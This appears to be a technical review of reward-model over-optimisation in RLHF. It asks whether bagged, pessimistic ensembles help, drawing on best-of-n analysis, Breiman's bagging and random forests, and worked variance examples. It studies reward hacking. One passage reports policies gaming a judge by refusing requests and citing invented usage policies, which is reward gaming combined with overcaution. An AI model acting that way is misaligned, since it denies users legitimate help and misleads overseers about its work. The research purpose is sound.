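# Do bagged, pessimistic ensembles of reward models reduce reward over-optimisation?

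## Reward models, over-optimisation and the proposal to ensemble them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like that response. Developers use reward models to train language models on tasks where nobody can write a rule for a good answer, such as summarising an article or giving advice. People compare a limited number of responses, and the reward model learns from their choices. The language model (the "policy" in reinforcement learning) then learns from the reward model, which can score millions of responses without further human comparisons. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

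A reward model's score is only an estimate of how good a response is. A policy that searches hard for high scores will find responses that the reward model overrates, and past some point the score keeps rising while the responses get worse. This is over-optimisation, also called reward hacking. One proposed remedy is to train several reward models on resampled comparisons and give the policy a cautious summary of their scores. The proposal draws on work from the 1990s by the statistician Leo Breiman, who argued that averaging many predictors, each fitted to its own resampled copy of the data, gives a steadier prediction than a single one.

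### Learning a score from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the method up to deep networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and said which they preferred. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give than absolute scores in some domains. With a language model, people compare two responses to the same prompt.

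The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into a score. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The model sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average, over all the collected pairs, of

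loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the response the person chose and y⁻ the one they passed over. A pair in the wrong order costs a lot. A pair in the right order by a wide margin costs almost nothing.

This loss depends only on the difference between two scores on the same prompt. Adding a number C(x) to every score on prompt x leaves the loss unchanged, even if C(x) is different for every prompt. The data therefore determine how far a response scores above or below another response to the same prompt, but not whether it should score 4 or 14. This is harmless for a single reward model but causes problems when several have to be combined.

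### Two ways to optimise against the score

The simpler way leaves the policy's weights alone. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger n means harder optimisation, and researchers measure how hard by the KL divergence between the new distribution of responses and the old one: the average, over responses from the new policy π, of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where π₀ is the policy at the start. For best-of-n the usual formula is

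KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The expression above can be derived from the rank of the selected response. Let u be the fraction of the policy's possible responses that score below it. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density n·u^(n−1), and the KL divergence between these two densities is the expression above. It gives 1.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for ten samples, 5.9 for a thousand and 10.0 for sixty thousand. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. For example, if a model has only two possible outputs, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large n is. The formula is close to exact when no single response is likely to turn up twice among the n, which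 is normal for long text.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights themselves, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Here developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and maximise

average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π‖π₀),

with τ setting the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution has a closed form: π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/τ). Each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A small τ lets high scores dominate. The offset C(x) multiplies every response to a prompt by the same factor and so drops out, just as it drops out when best-of-n picks a winner.

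### The gold-reward experiment

Measuring over-optimisation directly requires human judgements at every stage of the optimisation, and enough of them to detect small changes. To avoid that expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded the gold score throughout.

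One prompt in their paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten samples, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and that answer's gold score was 0.48. Among a hundred samples, it scored a sentence about a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold score was −0.34. Results on single prompts are noisy, and the gold score on this one had recovered at thirty thousand samples. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises smoothly, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

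Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward R, counted from zero at the starting policy, against the distance d = √KL. Two formulas fitted:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

In both formulas, α describes the early gain and β describes how strongly the curve bends down, and the coefficients take different values for the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then ran n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new points. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot hold very near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024)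 reports that it also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model.

Larger reward models did better. Their β was smaller, so the decline set in later and the peak was higher, and the coefficients changed smoothly enough with size to allow predictions. More data also helped, though Gao and colleagues found no clean law for its effect. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons did not change the gold score, while using four times as many fresh comparisons raised it substantially. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since found a law for data in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain in gold reward rose linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.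 This growth is very slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%.

Enlarging the policy and adding a KL penalty both had less effect than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, keeping the policy closer to its starting point without increasing the gold reward at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result for the penalty could depend on their training settings.

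If a proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, selecting for high scores partly selects for lucky noise, so the gold reward comes out lower than the score. But the gold reward still rises with the score, at a rate equal to the variance of the gold reward divided by the combined variance of gold reward and noise, so this kind of noise can't explain why the gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to a different failure, in which the policy moves outside what the training data covered. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

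Averaging several reward models is a natural way to reduce independent noise, but it is much less obvious that averaging would correct a rule about length that they may all have learned from the same comparisons.

An imperfect proxy does not always produce a hump. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. This proxy ranks every response correctly, so it can do no damage under best-of-n. The damage comes from error that is larger on the responses the optimiser favours.

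The researchers acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want, and that results from synthetic labels might not transfer because reward models are substantially correlated with one another.

Over-optimisation still occurs in newer models than those Gao and colleagues studied. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a 120-billion-parameter gold judge and found the same rise and fall in gold scores when the training judges scored without reasoning first. Models trained with judges that did reason first earned high gold scores by refusing requests and citing invented usage policies. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report that a stronger grader reduces but does not eliminate the exploitation of written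 checklists. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, still measured a small amount of over-optimisation after four rounds of fresh preferences and retraining.

### The proposal

Reward models have been trained on resampled data since the method was introduced. Christiano and colleagues trained each predictor on a bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement from the comparisons they had collected and equal to them in number. They normalised the predictors and averaged them, which is bagging in Breiman's sense. They used the disagreement between predictors to choose which clips to show people next, but did not subtract it from the reward.

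The later proposal does subtract it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) traces the principle, under the name of pessimism, to earlier work in reinforcement learning: estimate how uncertain each score is, and take that amount off. With an ensemble, the spread of the members' scores supplies the estimate. The usual ways to combine k scores on one response are these:

- Mean: the sum of the scores divided by k.
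- Median: the middle score.
- Minimum: the lowest score.
- Penalised mean: the mean minus λ times the spread, with λ setting the degree of caution.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) measures the spread with the standard deviation, while *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) uses the variance.

The free offset C(x) can change which response the minimum favours. Suppose one member scores responses A and B at 5 and 4, and another scores them at 1 and 3. The minimum is 1 for A and 3 for B, so B wins. Now add 10 to both of the second member's scores, which leaves its training loss unchanged. The minimum becomes 5 for A and 4 for B, so A wins. With two members, the mean minus one standard deviation equals the minimum, so it flips as well. The plain mean favours B both times, because an offset moves both responses'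 means by the same amount. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the median and the minimum are meaningless unless the members' scores share a zero point. They add a small term to the loss, proportional to (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², which pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes a minimum over an ensemble of rewards implied by trained policies, and instead assumes that the true reward averages zero on every prompt. A single overall shift for each member would not be enough, since the offsets can differ from prompt to prompt.

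With the zero settled, the case for a bagged, pessimistic ensemble rests on a chain of four claims:

1. Resampling the training data makes the members differ.
2. Because they differ, their errors across the responses to a prompt are only weakly correlated.
3. Disagreement between members therefore marks the responses whose scores are wrong.
4. A pessimistic score lowers the reward on those responses, and so keeps the policy away from them.

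A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the distinct comparisons, but the ensemble members may still start from the same pretrained network and learn from labels with the same biases. They could then differ in small ways and agree on the large mistakes. Weak correlation between their errors matters because averaging removes only the part of the error that members do not share. Afrin and Shihab (2026) distinguish two kinds of shared error in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. An offset that applies equally to every response to a prompt cancels when the policy chooses among those responses, but an error that all members make on particular responses remains and creates no disagreement. If every member overrates long answers by the same amount, the spread of their scores on a long answer stays small, and a penalty on that spread barely lowers the reward.

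Ensemble members may also give different scores to a response because it is unusual and good. Penalising that disagreement then steers the policy away from a better answer.

The argument for taking the minimum score requires a less demanding condition than weak correlation. Coste and colleagues reason that the minimum is safe as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. Typical responses may easily meet this condition, but optimising the policy selects for high combined scores, so it will tend to find any responses that every member overrates, even if they are rare.

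## Bagged trees and random forests: what resampling and feature subsetting do to variance

The first two claims in that chain, that resampling makes the members differ and that their errors then correlate only weakly, come from work on decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions about single features, such as whether a house has more than six rooms, then predicts the average outcome or the most common class among the training cases in the same final group. The fitting algorithm is greedy, choosing at each step the question that reduces the error most. When questions about two different features would reduce the error by nearly the same amount at the first step, changing a few training cases can change which one is chosen, and with it the whole tree below.

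### Breiman's procedure

Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, made use of this instability. Bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", fits a tree to each of 25 or 50 bootstrap samples drawn from the N training cases. It then averages the trees' outputs to predict a number, or takes their majority vote to predict a class.

The justification starts from an ideal case. Suppose a researcher could collect many independent training sets L, fit a predictor φ(x, L) to each, and average the results into φ_A(x). For an input x with outcome y,

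average of (y − φ(x, L))² = (y − φ_A(x))² + variance of φ(x, L).

The averaged predictor's squared error is therefore lower than a typical single predictor's by exactly the variance of the predictions across training sets. In practice, there is only one training set, so bagging uses bootstrap samples in place of fresh ones, which loses some accuracy. Breiman concluded that bagging helps when the learner is unstable, meaning that small changes in the data cause large changes in the predictor, and that it can slightly harm a stable one.

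Bagging trees reduced error by a large amount. On the simulated three-class waveform problem, a single tree misclassified 29.1% of test cases and 50 bagged trees misclassified 19.3%. Since no classifier can get below 14% on that problem, bagging removed about two thirds of the avoidable error. On Boston house prices, bagging 25 trees cut the mean squared error from 20.0 to 11.6.

Bagging did not improve nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training case. Their error rates stayed the same to the first decimal on all six datasets that Breiman tried. Each bootstrap sample has a 63% chance of containing any given training case, so a test case's nearest neighbour is almost certain to appear in most of 100 samples, and the majority vote gives the same label as the unbagged classifier.

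Breiman also varied the number of trees on the waveform problem. The error was 21.8% with 10 trees, 19.4% with 25, and 19.3% with both 50 and 100. Adding trees beyond 25 barely helped, so something else was limiting the benefit.

### The variance of an average

Suppose an ensemble has B members, each with variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their mean is the sum of B variances and B(B − 1) covariances, divided by B²:

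Var(mean) = [Bσ² + B(B − 1)ρσ²]/B² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B.

More members shrink only the second term. With σ² = 1, the variance of the mean is:

| Correlation ρ | 1 member | 5 members | 25 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

If the correlation between members is 0.9, five members remove 8% of the variance and an unlimited number would remove 10%. Five members with a correlation of 0.5 remove far more of it than any number at 0.9.

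### What the correlation measures

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009), in the textbook chapter *Random Forests*, warn that ρ in this formula is easy to misread. It is the correlation between two trees' predictions at a single input x, where the trees are grown on separate bootstrap samples of the same training set. The correlation is taken over both repeated draws of the training set from the population and the randomisation used to grow the trees.

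Once the dataset is fixed, the trees are independent draws. One bootstrap sample carries no information about the next, so the covariance between two predictions at x, given the data, is zero. All the correlation comes from the dataset that the trees share. Write V_data for the variance that comes from the dataset, and V_random for the variance that resampling adds on top. Then

σ² = V_data + V_random, and ρ = V_data/(V_data + V_random).

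The floor ρσ² is therefore V_data itself. An ensemble of unlimited size still depends on which dataset the researcher happened to collect.

One can also fix two members and correlate their errors over many test inputs. The chain's claim about errors across the responses to a prompt uses correlation in this sense. Suppose that every reward model, whichever comparisons it trained on, overrates a response by 0.01 points per word. For any one response, this error is the same over all training sets, so it adds nothing to ρ in the variance formula. But over responses of different lengths, it makes the members' errors rise and fall together. An ensemble could therefore have a low correlation over training sets and a high one over responses.

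O'Connell (2026), in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, derived a version of the variance formula that holds exactly for forests with fixed inputs and random outcomes. In a simulation with 400 cases, the variance of the forest's prediction levelled off within 1.3% of the predicted floor. O'Connell proves that the floor is above zero whenever trees can reuse the same noisy observation, and says it can also come from trees that find the same splits, even when they train on separate observations. But two trees that train on separate, independent outcomes have independent sampling errors at a fixed input, however similar their splits. They do share any systematic mistake that those splits produce, and this appears as correlation over inputs.

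### When resampling gains nothing

The sample mean is the simplest stable learner. If n independent observations each have variance v, their mean has variance v/n. Resampling adds nearly the same amount again, so the mean of a bootstrap sample has variance of about 2v/n. Two bootstrap means from one dataset share only the variance that comes from the data, so their correlation is n/(2n − 1), or about one half. Averaging more bootstrap means therefore lowers the variance towards a floor of exactly v/n, the variance of the ordinary mean.

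So bagging gains nothing here, even though the table shows a 40% reduction in variance for five members at ρ = 0.5. The table compares the ensemble with one of its own members, which has twice the variance of the mean of the full dataset. The average of five bagged means has a variance of about 1.2v/n, slightly more than the v/n without bagging. The fair comparison for a bagged ensemble is always with one model trained on the full dataset.

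Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Analyzing Bagging*, showed that how much bagging reduces variance depends on whether the learner makes hard decisions. They analysed a predictor that outputs 1 if the sample mean is at or below a threshold and 0 otherwise, like a split in a decision tree. When the threshold is exactly the true mean, half of all training sets give 1 and half give 0, no matter how large they are, so the variance is 1/4. The bagged predictor outputs the fraction of bootstrap samples whose mean is at or below the threshold, which smooths the jump between 0 and 1 into a slope. In large samples this fraction is uniform between 0 and 1 over training sets, so its variance is 1/12, a third of the original. Bühlmann and Yu found only a marginal gain for MARS, a regression method that joins straight lines at a kink and so has no jump to smooth.

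Friedman and Hall (2007), in *On bagging and nonlinear estimation*, considered estimators that minimise an objective such as a negative log-likelihood. They model the objective as a smooth bowl with bumps whose positions shift from sample to sample. Averaging over resamples partly cancels these bumps, which removes some of the nonlinear variation in the estimate. They expect bagging to help little if the bumps keep appearing in the same place, because such bumps are mostly systematic.

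Bagging has a small effect on smooth statistics, and not always a favourable one. *Observations on Bagging*, by Buja and Stuetzle, studied statistics that combine averages over single observations, pairs, triples and so on. The variance of such statistics is normally of order 1/N. Bagging changed it only by an amount of order 1/N², and sometimes increased it. Bagging also raised squared bias for all but linear statistics. Bias here means the distance from what the same statistic would give with unlimited data, which may itself be wrong. The paper also found that ordinary bootstrap samples give almost the same bagged result as random halves of the data drawn without replacement. In this respect, bagging a reward model is like training each member on half of the comparisons.

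These results suggest what would happen to a reward model with fixed features. Suppose a frozen network turns each response into a vector f(x, y), and training fits only the weights w in r(x, y) = w·f(x, y). The Bradley-Terry loss then becomes logistic regression on the difference between the two vectors in each pair, which is a smooth, convex problem. With many more comparisons than features, the fitted weights behave like a sample mean, because they are close to their large-sample value plus an average of small contributions, one from each comparison.

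In the smallest example, people compare responses A and B 400 times and choose A 70% of the time. The fitted gap between the two scores is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Across fresh sets of 400 comparisons, this gap has a standard deviation of about 0.11. If the gap is instead fitted to a bootstrap sample of each set, its standard deviation is about 0.15. Two bootstrap gaps from the same set have a correlation of about one half, so the average of many has a standard deviation of about 0.11, the same as for a single fit to the original set.

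None of these papers tested preference data, so applying their results to Bradley-Terry models is an inference. The inference fails when there are so many features that some choice of weights ranks every training pair correctly, because the weights then grow indefinitely unless a penalty limits them. It also does not cover reward models whose training changes the network itself, and Breiman classed neural networks as unstable learners.

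### Random forests

To lower the correlation between trees, which limits the gain from bagging, *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) keeps the bootstrap samples and adds a second source of randomness. At every split, the algorithm draws m of the p features at random and chooses the best split among those alone. Without this restriction, nearly every tree would split first on a dominant feature.

Hastie and colleagues simulated how restricting each split to m randomly chosen features affects variance. They used 50 equally useful features and, for each value of m, 500 training sets of 100 cases. As m fell, the total variance of a single tree hardly changed over much of the range, but the part due to the training set shrank and the part due to randomisation grew. Averaging many trees removes the part due to randomisation, so the forest's variance fell. Its bias rose, however, because trees that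 had to choose from a few random features fitted the true function less well, and at small m this outweighed the reduction in variance.

Breiman described the trade-off for classification with two quantities. The margin on a test case is the share of trees that vote for the correct class minus the share that vote for the most popular wrong class. The strength s is the average margin over test cases. The forest misclassifies a case when the margin is negative, which means that it has fallen more than s below its average. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often that can happen to Var(margin)/s². And because the margin is an average over trees, its variance is an average of covariances between pairs of trees, which cannot exceed ρ̄(1 − s²). When s is positive, this gives

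error rate ≤ ρ̄(1 − s²)/s².

Here ρ̄, which differs from the ρ in the variance formula, is a correlation between two trees' individual margins over test cases, with the trees held fixed. A tree's margin is +1 if it votes for the correct class, −1 if it votes for the forest's most popular wrong class, and 0 otherwise.

Breiman tested the idea on a simulated problem with ten classes and 1,000 weakly informative inputs, where even perfect knowledge of the probabilities would leave an error of 1.0%:

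| Features tried per split | Error of a single tree | Strength s | Correlation ρ̄ | Error of the forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.069 | 0.012 | 10.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.22 | 0.045 | 3.0% |
| 25 | 60% | 0.28 | 0.065 | 2.8% |

The forest with the lowest correlation did worst, because its trees were too weak. It was also still improving when Breiman stopped adding trees at 2,500. By contrast, on a set of sonar recordings with 60 inputs, strength stopped rising at about four features per split while correlation kept climbing, and the error was lowest at roughly four to eight features. The bound is very loose. For the best forest in the table, it guarantees only an error below about 76%, so it is useful for identifying what matters but not for predicting the error.

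For numerical predictions, Breiman proved that a forest's mean squared error is at most ρ̄ times the average mean squared error of its trees, provided that each tree's predictions have the right overall mean. Here ρ̄ is a weighted correlation between two trees' residuals over test cases. Bias shared by all the trees raises ρ̄, as does noise in the outcomes. Because ρ̄ includes mistakes that would recur with every training set, it is closer to what a user of reward models needs to know.

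### Does decorrelation explain the success of forests?

Hastie and colleagues wrote that the improvements from bagging and forests are "solely a result of variance reduction". Breiman had earlier suggested, in the closing remarks of his 2001 paper, that forests also "act to reduce bias", though the mechanism was not obvious. Chen, Klusowski and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search*, report that the field still has no complete consensus.

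Mentch and Zhou (2020) offer a rival account, in which feature subsetting is a form of regularisation. Subsetting lowers the effective degrees of freedom, a measure of how closely the fitted values follow the noise in the outcomes, so it should help mainly on noisy data. Liu and Mazumder (2024) tested this in *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance* by trimming bagged trees until the ensemble had the same degrees of freedom as a forest. The forest beat ordinary bagging when the data were noisy, but the trimmed ensemble did not beat ordinary bagging at any noise level.

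Liu and Mazumder then built a case in which forests reduce bias. The outcome rises steadily with one feature, X₁, and drops by one point when a second feature, X₂, lies between 0.60 and 0.65. Isolating that band takes two splits on X₂, and the first brings little benefit alone, so a greedy tree keeps splitting on X₁ and often misses the band. In a forest, X₂ is sometimes the only feature available for a split, so a tree can find the band. With little noise, the test error was 0.046 for bagging and 0.029 for the forest.

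The most useful evidence on decorrelation comes from Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *When do Random Forests work?*, who measured correlation, variance and bias in the same simulations. Their correlation is the one in the variance formula, taken over training sets and averaged over test inputs. Each cell below gives the figure for bagging and then for a forest:

| Simulated data | Tree correlation | Ensemble variance | Squared bias | Test error |
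|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, very noisy | 0.15 → 0.09 | 15.15 → 8.44 | 0.38 → 0.89 | 115.7 → 109.5 |
| Linear, little noise | 0.15 → 0.06 | 0.45 → 0.21 | 0.93 → 1.32 | 2.20 → 2.34 |
| Narrow band, little noise | 0.20 → 0.13 | 0.010 → 0.005 | 0.013 → 0.006 | 0.044 → 0.032 |

Feature subsetting lowered the correlation between trees and the ensemble's variance in every case. In the linear problem, it lowered the correlation most when there was little noise, but the random forest then had higher total error than bagged trees because the added bias outweighed the reduction in variance. Decorrelation therefore explains the fall in variance but does not predict whether total error will fall.

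Part of the disagreement about bias comes from different comparisons. A forest has the same expected prediction as one of its own randomised trees, so Hastie and colleagues are right that averaging them cannot change the bias. But randomised trees can have a lower bias than the trees in a bagged ensemble, as the narrow band shows. *Exogenous Randomness Empowering Random Forests* (2024) reports that forests have lower squared bias and lower variance than a single tree, but that comparison does not establish how much of the gain over bagging comes from feature subsetting. Revelas and colleagues add that an average error can legitimately be split into bias and variance in two ways, and that the same improvement can count as bias reduction under one and variance reduction under the other.

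Chen and colleagues dropped the bootstrap and studied a simpler greedy procedure that adds features to a regression one at a time, each chosen from a random subset. With uncorrelated features, the ordinary procedure keeps the k strongest at full weight and drops the rest. Averaging many randomised runs gives each feature a weight that declines smoothly with its rank, much as bagging turned Bühlmann and Yu's jump into a slope. Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this averaging lowers the training error without raising the degrees of freedom, and so lowers the prediction error. The benefit depends on the greedy search making all-or-nothing choices, so it may not carry over to reward models trained by gradient descent.

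### A steadier average and a measure of spread

Bagging refits a model to resampled data and averages the results. The spread among the refitted models shows roughly how much the model would have changed if the researcher had collected different data. Palamara's *Statistical Machine Learning* introduces the bootstrap as a way to assess an estimator's variance, and Pleiss's *Lecture 16* (2025) also covers uncertainty before variance reduction. Pessimistic aggregation relies on the spread among members, whereas the gains in Breiman's error tables come from averaging.

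Bagging can fail to improve a learner's predictions and still give a good estimate of their sampling error. For the sample mean, averaging the bootstrap fits does not improve the estimate, but their spread measures the sampling error almost perfectly. A reward model with fixed features should behave the same way, so bagging it could still make sense in a pessimistic ensemble, which uses the spread. Retraining it with new random seeds would not make sense, because when there is a single best set of weights, every fully trained run gives the same scores and the spread is zero, whatever the sampling error.

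For trees, the spread among members is much too large as a measure of the average's error. Given the data, the variance among members is (1 − ρ)σ² on average, while the average of a large ensemble has a sampling variance of ρσ², so the ratio of the two is (1 − ρ)/ρ. At ρ = 0.5 the ratio is 1, and the spread is accurate. At ρ = 0.9 it is one ninth, and the spread greatly understates the error. In Revelas and colleagues' linear simulation with equal amounts of signal and noise, the ratio is about 6 for bagging and 12 for the forest. Decorrelating the members therefore makes the average more reliable but also makes its uncertainty look larger relative to its actual error. Adjusting the penalty weight λ could correct for this if the ratio were the same for every input, but ρ varies from input to input, so no single λ can.

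Neither the average nor the spread reveals a bias that is present in every resample. If A and B are equally good but people choose A in 70% of the 400 comparisons because it is longer, the true gap is zero. Every bootstrap sample still contains roughly the same 70% majority, so the members' estimates of the gap are near 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.11. With 40,000 comparisons, the standard deviation falls to 0.011 but the estimated gap stays near 0.85. Subtracting one standard deviation then lowers A's score from 0.85 to 0.84, with B's score fixed at zero.

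## A worked example with five reward models: the mean, the minimum and the penalised mean

Suppose five trained reward models score many responses to the same prompt. Write member j's score for response y as

rⱼ(y) = v(y) + c(y) + uⱼ(y).

Here v is the response's true quality, c is the error shared by all five members, and uⱼ is the private error of member j. Across responses, c has variance ρσ² and each uⱼ has variance (1 − ρ)σ². The variables v, c and all the uⱼ are independent Gaussians with mean zero. Each member's total error therefore has variance σ². Any two members' errors share only c, so their correlation across responses, with the members held fixed, is ρ.

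If σ² and the variance of v are both 1, a single member ranks a random pair of responses correctly 75% of the time. Coste and colleagues report validation accuracies of 60–75% for their reward models, so these values are plausible.

### Equal spread on every response

The error of the five-member mean is c plus the average of the private errors, so its variance is ρσ² + 0.2(1 − ρ)σ².

The error of the minimum is c plus the lowest of the private errors. The lowest of five standard normal values is −1.163 on average, so the minimum lies on average 1.163·σ√(1 − ρ) below v + c. This average gap is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect their ranking. But the lowest of five values varies more than their average does. Its variance is 0.448 for standard normal values (Hastings, Mosteller and colleagues, 1947, *Low Moments for Small Samples*), so the minimum's error has variance ρσ² +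 0.448(1 − ρ)σ².

The penalised mean subtracts λ times the variance of the five scores, and Coste and colleagues found that λ = ½ worked best for best-of-n. Among independent Gaussian errors with equal variances, the sample variance is independent of the sample average. A large spread therefore gives no hint that the mean is wrong, and the penalty only adds noise. With λ = ½ and σ² = 1, it adds 0.08(1 − ρ)² to the variance of the error:

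| Correlation ρ | Mean | Penalised mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

In this model, no rule that uses only these scores can beat the mean. Given all five scores, a response's expected true quality is their mean divided by 1 + ρ + (1 − ρ)/5. The response with the highest mean therefore has the highest expected quality, and a pessimistic rule that picks a different one does worse on average.

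To see how much the mean gains, let E be the variance of its error and Mₙ the expected largest of n standard normal values. In best-of-n, the winning score averages Mₙ√(1 + E), and each point of score is worth 1/(1 + E) points of true quality. The winner's expected quality is therefore Mₙ/√(1 + E):

| Scorer | Best of 16 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.25 | 1.77 | 2.29 |
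| Mean of five, ρ = 0.9 | 1.27 | 1.81 | 2.34 |
| Mean of five, ρ = 0.5 | 1.40 | 1.98 | 2.56 |
| Mean of five, ρ = 0 | 1.61 | 2.29 | 2.96 |
| Perfect scorer | 1.77 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The last row is Mₙ itself. *From Curiosity to Caution* multiplies Mₙ by the standard deviation of the true reward to get an upper bound for any method of selecting among n responses with Gaussian rewards.

A single model could match the ensemble by choosing from more responses. At ρ = 0.9, it would need 17 or 18 responses to equal five models choosing from 16, so the four extra models help as much as one or two extra responses. It would need about 26 responses at ρ = 0.5 and a little over 50 at ρ = 0.

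The formula does not work for the minimum, whose error is not Gaussian. All five private errors have to be high at once for the minimum to be high, which makes its upper tail thin. At ρ = 0, the minimum exceeds its average by more than 2 on 0.03% of responses, while a Gaussian with the same variance would do so on 0.14%. Putting that variance, 0.448, into the formula would understate the quality of the responses that the minimum selects.

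### Heavy tails

True quality rises with n in every row of the table, so this example has no downturn, as Gao and colleagues argued for Gaussian noise. They link such noise to the early slope α of their curves. If they are right, averaging away private Gaussian noise would make the early gain steeper without removing the later decline.

Heavy-tailed errors can produce a downturn. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x. Suppose quality and error are both standard normal, and a response scores 10. The most likely explanation is a quality of 5 and an error of 5, since an error of 10 on a response of average quality is e²⁵ times less likely. If the error is heavy-tailed instead, the most likely explanation for an extreme score is one enormous error, so the score is almost no evidence of quality.

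In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved both sides of this contrast for errors that are independent of quality. Their results describe the expected quality of responses that score above a threshold, as the threshold rises. If the error meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, expected quality returns to the average of all responses. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit.

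Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, obtained matching results for best-of-n when quality is bounded. As n grows, expected quality climbs towards the best possible value with Gaussian errors. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exactly exponential, it levels off below that value, and with heavy-tailed errors it eventually falls back to the average. In simulations with errors from Student's t distribution, quality peaked and fell before n = 512 when the distribution had between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at n = 512, although the errors are also heavy-tailed. So a curve that is rising at the largest n measured may turn down later.

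Heavy tails also weaken the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues take the responses that score above a high threshold t and raise their combined probability to c/t. This adds about c to the average score, however large c is, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. Best-of-n cannot do this, because it multiplies the probability of any response by at most n. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem for a broad class of reward distributions, including some heavy-tailed ones.

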